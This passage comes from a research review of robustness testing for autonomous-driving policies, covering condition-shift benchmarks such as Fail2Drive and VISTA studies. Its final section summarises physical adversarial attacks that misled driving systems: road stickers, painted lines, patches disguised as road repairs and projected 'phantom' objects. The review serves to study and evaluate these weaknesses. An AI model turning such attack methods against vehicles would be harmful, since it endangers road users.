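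Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied this rule to three steering networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition. They altered real road images with effects such as fog, rain, blur and extra brightness. Several angles may be safe on the same road, so the rule needs a tolerance. If yᵢ is the human driver's angle for image i and ŷᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, the network passes when

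(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE.

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and the tester chooses λ. With a larger λ, the test flags less harmless variation but misses more real faults. The tolerance also grows with the MSE, so a less accurate network is allowed larger errors. With λ = 1, the most accurate of the three networks could be wrong by 5.6 degrees and the least accurate by 7.9 degrees.

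DeepTest found thousands of violations of the rule. The mean squared error was 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on the originals, but most of that gap results from how violations are defined, because an image counts as one only if its error is large.

Some alterations also change the correct steering angle. If a tester rotates an image by 30 degrees, nobody can say what the new angle should be. Tian and colleagues therefore counted only alterations that left the network's average error close to normal. This filter removes false alarms, but it could also remove a real fault. If a certain density of fog made a network fail on almost every image, the average error would rise and the filter would exclude that fog density as an invalid test.

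Rain and snow cause a deeper problem because they affect the road as well as the image. If snow cuts the tyres' grip to a quarter, braking from a given speed takes four times the distance, and the car must halve its speed to stop within the original distance. Rain and snow also hide distant hazards. The car therefore needs to slow down, even though the right steering angle may stay the same. A policy that drove identically in sunshine and snow would be dangerous, yet it would pass the simple rule that changing the weather should not change the driving.

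Later testers wrote rules that require the car's driving to change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11 rules in CARLA. Five require the car to slow down, for example when day becomes night or sunshine becomes rain. The other six require unchanged steering, and some of these are doubtful. One requires the same steering when an obstacle ahead becomes larger, although the car may need to steer further around a wider obstacle. Replacing buildings with trees would have been a clear test of irrelevant scenery, but the study had to leave that rule out because CARLA's maps are fixed.

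*MarMot* (2023) points out that passing such a rule does not prove that the driving is correct. Letting the policy drive the car in each condition is a stronger test, because a policy that always steers straight can pass the rule but will fail at a bend.

### Five factors and fifteen conditions

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) ran closed-loop tests of this kind in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera viewpoints from real recordings (Amini, Wang and colleagues, *VISTA 2.0*, 2021). A policy can therefore steer away from the recorded path and still receive a realistic image.

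Mallak and Maalouf describe each condition by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other actors (cars or animals). They test policies in conditions that differ from the training condition in a set number of factors. They trained their main policies on 14 recordings of rural scenes with cars on dry summer days. The five factors allow 96 combinations, and the main comparison covers 15 besides the training condition. Five of these differ from it in one factor, seven in two and three in three. Each episode lasted less than seven seconds (at most 200 steps at 30 steps per second).

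Three policies learned from the images alone: a fully connected network, which treats the image as one long list of pixels; a convolutional network, which scans it for local patterns; and a vision transformer, which splits it into patches and learns how they relate. Three more policies put a small vision transformer on top of features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, large pretrained image models whose weights stayed fixed during training. Two others received 16 frames instead of one.

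| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean success | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | – | – | – | 36.9% | – |
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 16.8 ms |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 16.8 ms |
| Recurrent convolutional, 16 frames | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 17.3 ms |
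| DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The convolutional network and the single-frame vision transformer both succeeded in every episode under their training condition. The convolutional network's success rate fell by almost 60 points at the first change and hardly at all after that.

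The policies with pretrained features did slightly better with three changes than with two, but this does not mean that a third change helps. The BLIP-2 policy's two worst results were 60.6% with cars and 63.6% with animals, both on dry city streets by day. These conditions differ from training in one and two factors respectively, so neither is included in the three-change average.

### What pretrained features contribute

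Pretrained features raised mean success by 27 to 31 points over the best policy without them. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 were trained on huge image collections that almost certainly included snow, night scenes and city streets, so conditions missing from the driving policy's training data had probably appeared in the pretraining data. The pretrained models also add much network capacity, and the comparison does not separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining.

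Earlier tests on a real car support the benefit of pretrained features. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy that used BLIP-2 features with one trained from scratch. On a rural test track, the safety driver had to intervene 7.3 times per kilometre with the policy trained from scratch and never with the BLIP-2 policy. Each policy also made ten attempts to avoid each of five obstacles absent from training, including a pedestrian, a chair and a toy house. The policy trained from scratch failed 46 of its 50 attempts, and the BLIP-2 policy failed one.

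The BLIP-2 policy had the best features in Mallak and Maalouf's study, but it needed 2.4 seconds for each decision. That is far too slow for a road, since a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. The policy's high score presumably depended on the simulator waiting for each decision. CLIP features scored only 2.1 points lower and took about a thirty-fifth of the time. The BLIP-2 policy on Wang and colleagues' car made about three decisions per second, so much of the delay may come from how a program extracts the features.

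### Which changes hurt most

On average across the policies tested, changing the setting from countryside to city lowered success by about 31%, as did changing day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and changing summer to autumn lowered it by about the same amount.

The 6.9% drop reported for rain appears to describe one of the most robust policies rather than policies in general. It matches a single result in the detailed table, 93.1% for a BLIP-2 policy that had also been trained on city streets. All the rainy scenes were urban, so policies trained only in the countryside were never tested with rain as the only change.

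The effects of combined changes did not simply add up. Moving to the city and to night together lowered success by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore useful edges in the image. But the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of episodes on dry city streets by day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in daytime rain, and street lighting cannot explain the improvement in the rain.

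Another possible explanation is that the dry daytime drive followed a harder street, if Mallak and Maalouf used recordings similar to those in Wang and colleagues' study. The VISTA scenes in that study came from about two hours of real driving at different times of day, in different weather and in different seasons. Three of the four policies Wang and colleagues tested also did better on the rainy city day than on the dry one. Stochastic Patch Selection, the method from Mallak and colleagues that hides half the image, helped most on dry city streets by day.

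For other combinations, success fell by much more than the sum of the drops for each factor alone. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81%, compared with an average of 31% for night alone. These numbers are not a fair test of whether season and darkness make each other worse, because the 31% average includes much stronger policies. Only policies trained in spring could contribute to the 81%, and the one described had learned from five recordings without pretrained features. The largest drop for a single factor, 84.6% from autumn to spring, seems to come from a policy trained on just one recording.

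### More frames and more recordings

Giving the vision transformer 16 frames lowered its mean success from 57.2% to 49.2%. One possible cause is copying past motion, which made frame history harmful in earlier studies. But the 16-frame policy succeeded in only 61% of episodes in its own training condition, where the single-frame version never failed, and a first change of conditions lowered its success by only half a percentage point. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from poor driving in general.

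The benefit of more data was also smaller than reported. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of recordings from five to 14, but the five were from spring and the 14 from summer. A policy trained on five summer recordings scored 52.4%, so the gain with the season held constant was 4.8 points.

They also conclude that training in winter snow protects best against a single change, with 98% success compared with 65% for summer training. But only one condition in their detailed results differs from a snowy winter day with cars in a single factor. It replaces the cars with animals, which is one of the easiest changes for any policy. Across all unfamiliar conditions, the winter policy scored 50.9%, slightly below the summer policy.

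More varied training data had a clearer effect. Adding rural nights to the BLIP-2 policy's training raised its success on dry daytime city streets from 60.6% to 70.1%. Adding those city streets as well raised its success in the rainy city to 93.1%, from 80.7% with rural summer days alone. Success fell slightly in the original condition, from 100% to 98.9%, and in snow, from 99.1% to 94.1%.

### What a change of condition isolates

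Moving a driving policy from the countryside to a city changes the correct actions as well as the scenery, because city streets can have tighter bends, more parked vehicles and less room to pass them. A drop in success there is weak evidence that the policy depended on hedges or fields, since it may never have learned the necessary manoeuvres.

Night on a country road is closer to a pure change of appearance, but darkness also hides things. A policy may fail because the image lacks the information it needs, rather than because it relies on something irrelevant. Comparing two policies on the same images helps distinguish these causes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the policy trained from scratch lasted an average of 30% of each drive on summer nights and 14% in winter snow, while the policy with BLIP-2 features lasted 89% and 96%. The images therefore contained enough information to drive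 by, and the first policy failed to use it. The comparison does not identify which feature misled that policy, and the cars in these tests were also of unfamiliar types.

The VISTA simulator can add a misleading feature. When a car strays far from the centre of its lane, parts of the image turn black because the original camera never recorded that view. Wang and colleagues found that their policy had learned to use this darkness as a sign that it was off course, a cue that no real camera gives. At night, when much of the image is dark anyway, the cue would be harder to detect, so some of the drop in performance from day to night could come from the simulator.

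Altering a recorded image keeps the road, the traffic and the recorded path the same, which avoids the problem of different streets. But the altered images can be unrealistic. Darkening every pixel by the same proportion, for example, leaves out headlight glare, pools of street light and the extra noise that cameras produce in low light. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of systems that track a camera's position, warns that a benchmark made only of convenient image effects can lead people to choose the wrong design for the real condition.

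### Corrupted and missing camera images

Suites of standard image corruptions began in object recognition, where ImageNet-C made them a routine test for image classifiers. *RoboBEV* (2023) brought a similar suite to driving, applying eight corruptions to nuScenes: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour, failed cameras and lost frames. Its scores measure perception, such as how well a model detects objects, not whether the car would still plan a safe path.

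More recent test suites score the planned path. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupts nuScenes images with fog, snow, rain, blur and changes of brightness, then evaluates the predicted path. *PriorEye* (2026) overlays lens faults such as fingerprints and handprints and uses NAVSIM's planning score. When the lens was dirty, the score of its own planner, which also retrieves stored visual information about the place, fell less than its competitor's. That robustness can be useful, but Löwens and colleagues' memory planner uses no camera, so a dirty lens would not lower its score.

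Losing cameras can also have little effect if the test is easy. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that its planner's displacement error on nuScenes rose only from 0.59 to 0.68 m when it lost five of its six cameras and kept the front one. The collision rate rose from 0.09% to 0.22%, a difference of about six test samples. With blank images, the displacement error was 2.76 m.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model from the same family as Alpamayo-1.5, on 1,996 real recordings, with noise, fog, darkness or excess brightness added to every camera's images. The heaviest noise raised the average displacement error only from 2.00 to 2.30 m, and dense fog raised it to 2.09 m. But under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of plans shifted by more than 5 m from the plan for the clean images.

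The 5 m figure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at the path's 64 points, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 m per point, not a 5 m move sideways. A shift of that size can matter beside a parked car, but it does not show that the car would cross several lanes, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest. The model also generates its reasoning by random sampling, and even with a fixed seed, a tiny change in the image can lead to different words and a different path. Running the clean images with two seeds would show how much of the shift is due to sampling.

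Displacement error can also penalize sensible caution in bad weather. The human driver in these recordings had a clear view, so a model that slows down in the added fog departs from the human's trajectory and scores worse. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that some of the extra error may be proper caution, but they consider the largest shifts too erratic to be caution.

### Corrupted images on a real road

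In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted the live camera feed of a real car on a 450-metre public street with parked vehicles and no lane markings. The policy, a small network similar to PilotNet, controlled only the steering, and the speed stayed at 20 km/h.

The policy's errors on recorded images poorly predicted its failures on the road. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, and the five worst corruptions on recordings included none of the five worst on the road. On recordings, artificial raindrops caused more than twice as much steering error as image compression, but on the road the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops and failed with strong compression. Most combinations of corruption and strength had only one run, so individual failures may be due to chance.

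Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the policy on a mixture of clean and corrupted images and tested it with real sun glare, raindrops, mud on the windscreen and a wet road. The retrained policy completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. Many of the artificial effects did not look much like the real ones, so training on crude corruptions can protect against real changes in appearance, at least on the street where the policy was trained. Because the speed was fixed, the test could not show whether the policy would have slowed down on the wet road.

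## Adding irrelevant or unfamiliar objects to simulated routes

Moving a policy from country roads to a city changes the driving task as well as the scenery. In *Fail2Drive*, a CARLA benchmark from April 2026, Gerstenecker and colleagues avoid this by running each policy twice on the same stretch of road with the same traffic, once unaltered and once with a single change, such as a mailbox on the centre line or a zebra in place of a pedestrian.

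### One road in two versions

The benchmark has 100 such pairs, or 200 routes, with an average length of 219 metres. All are in Town 13, a simulated map of 100 square kilometres with suburbs, industrial districts and country roads. The changes fall into 17 scenario classes in four groups.

| Group | Classes | Examples of the change | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | Roadworks outside the car's lane, a crowd on the pavement, a mailbox on the centre line | Drive on as usual |
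| Longitudinal | 5 | Animals instead of pedestrians, a braking car without brake lights, a partly covered stop sign | Slow down or stop |
| Lateral | 3 | Unfamiliar obstacles, cars parked at odd angles, roadworks with parts missing | Steer around |
| Behaviour | 4 | A road blocked from edge to edge, pedestrians walking in the lane | Stop and wait, or follow slowly |

A policy's gap is the relative change in its score, (changed − ordinary) / ordinary. SimLingo succeeded on 79.3% of the ordinary routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, so its gap is (55.0 − 79.3) / 79.3 = −30.6%. Its driving score, which penalizes collisions less, fell by only 13.2%, from 82.6 to 71.7. Across the seven learned policies tested, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average.

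A small drop in score does not show that a policy is robust if it already drives badly. TCP, a simple policy with one camera, lost only 0.8% of its driving score, but it scored just 24.7 on the ordinary routes. UniAD's score rose by 84% in the lateral group, but only to 13.0. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their failure analysis to the four policies that drove the ordinary routes reliably: PlanT 2.0, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, a planner with six cameras.

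To check that the changed routes could be driven, they extended the rule-based program PDM-Lite to cover the new scenarios. It succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. Because the program receives the exact position of every object, its success proves that a safe course of action exists, but not that a policy could find one from camera images. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its routes and new objects but allow pretraining on general images and text.

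### When the right response is to do nothing

Each score below is the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) on the changed routes, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR). The relative change from the ordinary routes is in brackets.

| Policy | Robustness | Longitudinal | Lateral | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
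| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

The policies did best in the robustness group, where the average loss was about 4%. A policy trained on CARLA's own scenarios could easily have done worse, for example by learning to brake for any crowd, because those scenarios include pedestrians only where they matter.

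Roadworks to the right of the car's lane caused the clearest overreactions. SimLingo slowed down and prepared to cross into the lane on its left, but usually carried on. PlanT 2.0 swerved fully, as if the roadworks were in its path. It also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, placed about where a cone stands in CARLA's roadworks. PlanT 2.0 had only planned such swerves in open-loop tests, but on the simulated routes it carried them out, at the risk of hitting other vehicles.

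The scores understate these reactions because they hardly reflect the slowdown of about 10% by PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo.

### When the object matters but looks new

Policies coped fairly well when an unfamiliar object required only braking, with an average loss of 7.2% in this longitudinal group. Shape mattered more than surface appearance. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to detect deer and zebras, which have long legs, than pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD sometimes drew its "pedestrian" box around an animal's legs alone. Snow or stickers on stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

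Steering around unfamiliar objects was much harder, with an average loss of 33.6%. In the class with entirely new obstacles, HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo scored between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ scored 23. These obstacles were large and in plain view. TransFuser++'s laser scanner recorded one of them clearly, but the planner detected no object there. Many came from the same collection as CARLA's standard objects, so a strange visual style probably doesn't explain the results.

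Altered roadworks gave the sharpest contrast. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. TransFuser++'s fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. A harmonic mean of 0 means no run succeeded, even if the car covered part of the route.

The behaviour group had the largest average loss, 53.6%. On some of its routes, a lorry or a row of hay bales blocks the whole road, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator clears the way. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score on these routes even though it had the obstacle's exact position. TransFuser++ had the smallest loss, 26.7%, but in one run it detected the blocking vehicle and still planned to drive at full speed. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 on routes where pedestrians were walking in the lane ahead, and it had a collision in 87%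 of runs. The text it generated often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

All four policies failed when a wall blocked the road, and their scores fell from about 100 to 0. On four of the five routes, the wall showed a photograph of a road, and in one run SimLingo adjusted its path to match the road in the picture. But all four policies also failed at the brick wall on the fifth route, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures.

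The behaviour gap partly reflects how these pairs are built. For walls, blocked roads and pedestrians in the lane, the ordinary version of the route contains no hazard, so the gap includes the difficulty of responding to any hazard, familiar or not. In the longitudinal and lateral groups, the ordinary version contains a familiar hazard, such as a pedestrian where the changed version has a pig, so those gaps are better evidence of the effect of unfamiliarity.

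### Ignoring and noticing

TransFuser++ scored 93.7 at ignoring irrelevant things and 23 at avoiding unfamiliar obstacles, and both results may have the same cause. A policy that reacts only to the cones, signs and vehicles it learned from CARLA will correctly drive past a mailbox beside its lane, but it will also drive into one in the middle of the lane. A robustness score cannot distinguish this policy from one that detected the mailbox and determined that it was out of the way. Even a policy that followed its lane and reacted to nothing would pass most of the robustness routes.

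Ignoring irrelevant objects is evidence of understanding only if the same policy also responds to relevant ones. The clearest test would place the same object in the lane on one route and beside the lane on another, and count a success only if the policy responds correctly to both. *Fail2Drive* pairs most of its robustness routes with the same road without the added object, so it does not test policies this way.

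Training may improve one ability at the expense of the other. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) retrained a version of SimLingo on situations it had got itself into. An expert program took over around the time of a failure, sometimes just before a collision became unavoidable, and the policy learned from what the expert did. On the changed routes, the retrained policy succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 55% for the original SimLingo. The harmonic mean rose from 31.2 to 62.0 in the behaviour group but fell from 86.8 to 80.7 in the robustness group. They suspect that the retrained policy is too cautious near oddly arranged roadworks and runs out of time. With roadworks to the right of its lane, it succeeded on 60% of routes, compared with 100% without them.

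The gain in the behaviour group is large, but the loss in the robustness group may be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues' success rates for each class match their totals only if 14 classes have five route pairs each and three have ten. The robustness group then has 25 pairs, so one route changes its success rate by four percentage points. Zhong and colleagues had also replaced SimLingo's language model, which could account for some of the difference.

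### Scoring passable and blocked roads together

A later benchmark, from Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, comes closer to the check that *Fail2Drive* lacks. It builds on *Fail2Drive*'s software but changes one measured quantity in small steps, and it includes steps at which the car should stop. In one test, two cars parked on opposite sides of the road leave a gap that shrinks from 3.64 metres to nothing. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers count any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked. Their measure, decision accuracy, is

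½ × (share of passable runs completed without contact + share of blocked runs in which the car stops).

A policy that always stops scores 0.5, and one that never stops scores at most 0.5. The ordinary driving score does not limit such policies in this way, as the results for the four blocked widths show. Each policy drove each width three times.

| Policy | Stopped | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|
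| TransFuser++ | 12 of 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 39.1 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 52.2 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo got the highest driving score because it pushed through the parked cars and so completed more of the route than the policies that stopped. TFv6 had the best average decision accuracy of the learned policies, at 0.60, over this test and two left turns across oncoming traffic. BridgeDrive had the worst, at 0.26, although its driving score was among the highest.

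TFv6 also stopped unnecessarily when a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the roadside. It didn't drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including runs in which nothing reached into its lane. It passed every time only when the objects stuck out furthest, so the amount of road they blocked can't explain why it stopped.

In a separate test, Bulat and colleagues kept the geometry fixed and changed only the object, placing 14 different objects half a metre into the lane with about eight metres of free road beside them. TFv6 stayed behind the vending machine in two of three runs and a plastic chair in two of three, but it passed the other 12 objects every time. SimLingo, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ passed all 14. Four failures to pass in 42 runs are suggestive at most, but the method directly tests whether a policy reacts to what an object is or to how much road it takes up.

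This work also shows that using a rule-based driver to check whether a route is possible can reject a test that a learned policy could pass. In another test, a vending machine always left at least 2.32 metres free, but the rule-based driver hit it in all 36 runs. HiP-AD, a learned policy, passed it without contact in 20 runs.

### Newer policies on the same routes

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives *Fail2Drive* results for five planners that were not in the original comparison. TFv6 comes from Nguyen and colleagues' work on limiting the expert's information to what its student can observe, and BridgeDrive builds on a version of TFv6.

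| Planner | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.5% |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | −28.8% |

The best of these planners drive the ordinary routes much better than SimLingo or TransFuser++ did. Yet the average loss, about 22%, is almost the same as for the original seven. Performance has improved on the changed routes as well as the familiar ones, but the gap between them remains.

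Adding a second system that checks the planner has helped more. The *AutoAgent0* system detects objects separately, tests each planned path against fixed rules and, if it rejects them all, uses a large vision-language model to choose another manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the left. On the 80 route pairs not used for calibration, it raised SparseDriveV2's success on changed routes from 52.5% to 85.0%. Over the whole benchmark, success rose by 40 points in the behaviour group and did not change in the robustness group. So the system mainly supplied missing reactions to real hazards, without making the planner worse at ignoring harmless objects. The simulator was paused while the model chose a manoeuvre, typically for about four seconds, whereas real traffic would keep moving during that time.

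The highest scores on *Fail2Drive* come from the system in *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combines a frozen driving policy with hand-written driving skills that coding agents revise after examining earlier runs. With BridgeDrive as the policy, the system succeeded on 96.5% of routes, averaged over both versions. However, its code had already been revised based on *Fail2Drive* runs, so many of the situations were no longer new to it.

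The system raised SimLingo's average success rate from 67.2% to 80.0% before that revision and to 92.0% after it. The 80.0% result is the better guide to performance in unfamiliar situations. But some of the later improvement extended to routes that Huang and colleagues had kept out of development, where another policy, AutoMoT, had a driving score of 79.5 alone and 91.8 with the final system.

### How far the results reach

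A policy's overall *Fail2Drive* score is based on 100 route pairs, which is enough to establish a fall as large as SimLingo's. Scores for single classes are much weaker evidence. In a class with five pairs, each route accounts for 20 points. PlanT 2.0's fall from 100 to 0 comes only from the roadworks routes whose cones had been removed. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every policy three times, but repeating a route does not show how the policy would do on a different one.

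The simulator itself adds noise. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same settings and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A difference between the two routes in a pair may therefore come from this noise rather than the added object, so only averages over many pairs are informative.

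All the routes in *Fail2Drive* are in one simulated town. Gao and colleagues left CARLA benchmarks out of their study because the game-like images and small number of scripted scenes allow a policy to overfit to the simulator. *Fail2Drive* was built to reveal such overfitting, so this objection only partly applies to it. But a policy that has learned the usual patterns of CARLA's roadworks may fail for reasons that would not arise if it had learned from varied real streets.

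Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that success in CARLA is not enough for real roads, but they consider it a necessary first step. It may not be necessary for a policy trained on real images, which could fail in CARLA simply because the pictures look artificial. Photorealistic simulators partly avoid this problem. On one of them, NavSafe-∞, which has 280 safety-critical scenarios, SparseDriveV2 succeeded in 48.8% of cases alone and 63.6% with *AutoAgent0*. *AutoAgent0* therefore helps outside CARLA too, but these scenarios have no matched versions with and without an irrelevant object, so they cannot be used to test whether the false reactions seen in *Fail2Drive* also occur there.

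## Markings, patches and images placed to mislead the car

Gerstenecker and colleagues did not search for the most harmful objects when they chose those in *Fail2Drive*, but an attacker would. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or a scene designed to make a model err. In the simplest case, the attacker has a stored image x and may alter every pixel slightly. The attacker searches a set Δ of permitted changes for the change δ that makes the model's error on x + δ as large as possible. Such a change can mislead the model even when it is too faint for a person to notice, because thousands of altered pixels each push the output a little in the same direction.

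A pattern on a road, sign or billboard has to work under harder conditions than a change to a stored image, which only has to work once. The same pattern must work at distances and angles that change from frame to frame, in light the attacker does not control, and after a printer has shifted its colours. Faint changes disappear under these conditions, so physical patterns are usually easy to see but look unimportant.

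To steer a car out of its lane, a pattern must also keep fooling the lane-keeping system over many frames, while each small movement of the car changes what the camera sees next. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculate the effect of fooling the system for a single frame. Even if the system calls for a 90-degree turn, the car limits how fast the steering can change, so the steering turns by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by 0.3 millimetres, about a thousandth of the distance needed to leave the lane on a local road.

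A placed pattern is a nuisance feature because it doesn't change the road or the traffic. The model reacts to it because similar features were informative in its training data, where a dark edge along the road was usually a kerb and a white line usually marked a lane. An attacker can exploit even a cue that is reliable in ordinary driving by producing it without the thing it normally indicates.

### Stickers and painted lines

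Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the lab's researchers caused a Tesla on Autopilot to enter the oncoming lane by placing stickers on the road. Three stickers were enough, according to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*. That stretch of road had no lane lines, so Autopilot had no real markings to follow instead. The researchers had first found that Autopilot coped well with broken or partly hidden lane lines, and this tolerance may have made it more likely to accept a few stickers as a line. Tesla replied that a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so.

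Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) studied policies that turn camera images directly into steering in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*. They painted black lines, similar to skid marks, on roads in CARLA and used an optimisation program to position them. On a right-hand bend, the car collided in 95% of 600 runs under the most effective search. It collided in 7.5% of runs on a straight road and in none on a left-hand bend, although it entered the opposite lane in nearly every run there. The program kept returning to placements like those that had already worked, so these rates don't apply to randomly placed lines.

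The policy could sometimes recover on the straight road, which Boloor and colleagues attribute to training from randomly disturbed starting positions. Making the car follow a route the attacker chose was much harder than making it crash. Across six combinations of intended and false turns, the success rate for this kind of attack ranged from 0% to 26%.

To find out why the black lines made the policy steer the wrong way, the researchers traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the image. On the unaltered right-hand bend, these responses came mainly from the double yellow line, and the policy steered right (+0.58). When the black lines were added, the strongest responses came from them instead, and the policy steered left (−0.18). The responses resembled those on an ordinary left-hand bend, where they came mainly from the kerb and the policy also steered left (−0.24). The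 network had probably treated the painted lines as a kerb and steered away from them. This explanation rests on a single case, but it is consistent with PlanT 2.0 swerving for cones that blocked nothing.

### A patch that looks like a road repair

Sato and colleagues attacked automated lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. They used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system with public code, and designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs and left the real lane lines visible. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patches pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time. This took 0.9 seconds or less on average, while a driver typically needs 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. That gap weakens Tesla's answer that the driver can take over, as does a survey in which fewer than 15% of participants would have taken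 control on seeing such a patch.

With the largest patches tested, the attack that accounted for the car's movement succeeded in every scenario. A version designed for varied views of a single frame succeeded in half, and painted white lines covering the same area succeeded in 54%.

The researchers could not legally put a patch on a public road, so they tested parts of the attack separately. They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system steered 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees expected from the design, and it kept steering sharply left under 12 lighting conditions. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions.

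Finally, they drove a Toyota Camry past cardboard boxes at about 28 mph while feeding OpenPilot the lane-detection errors recorded in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false data and in none of the ten runs without it. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. This is good evidence that the car's other safety functions would not have corrected the error. But no single test combined a printed patch, a full-sized road and a moving car.

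### Projected pedestrians and split-second signs

Some misleading images need no optimisation. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested "phantoms", which are flat pictures of real objects shown by a projector or a digital billboard. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a billboard advertisement. Another commercial system, the Mobileye 630, issued false notifications in response to projected and billboard road signs.

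Unlike a black line or a dirty patch, a phantom shows a picture that a person would also recognise. The system errs by failing to detect that the object has no depth, gives off light or appears in an impossible place. SimLingo made a similar error when it followed the road in a photograph on a wall. Nassi and colleagues suggest that Tesla's system followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking for what appeared on camera even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing. There is good reason for that policy, since radar can miss a real pedestrian.

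In the first version of their paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) noted that attacks of this general kind had not yet occurred outside research.

### Whether a fooled component endangers the car

Many studies of altered traffic signs report how often a detector misses the sign in individual images. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether those misses would make a car run a stop sign. They printed altered signs, filmed them from a driver's position at 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often the detectors failed. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, as in a real system, and made it miss signs at the same rates.

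The attacks made the detectors miss the sign in up to 71% of frames, averaged over distance, but the car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. One reason is that a tracker registers an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, then drops it only after a long enough run of misses. Published trackers use limits of both six and 40 frames for that run. If a pattern has a 70% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign in six given consecutive frames is about 12%, and for 40 frames it is less than one in a million.

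The 71% figure was also misleading. It is an average over nine distance bands, and most of the attack's apparent success came from the five bands beyond 20 metres, where the detector did not recognise the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

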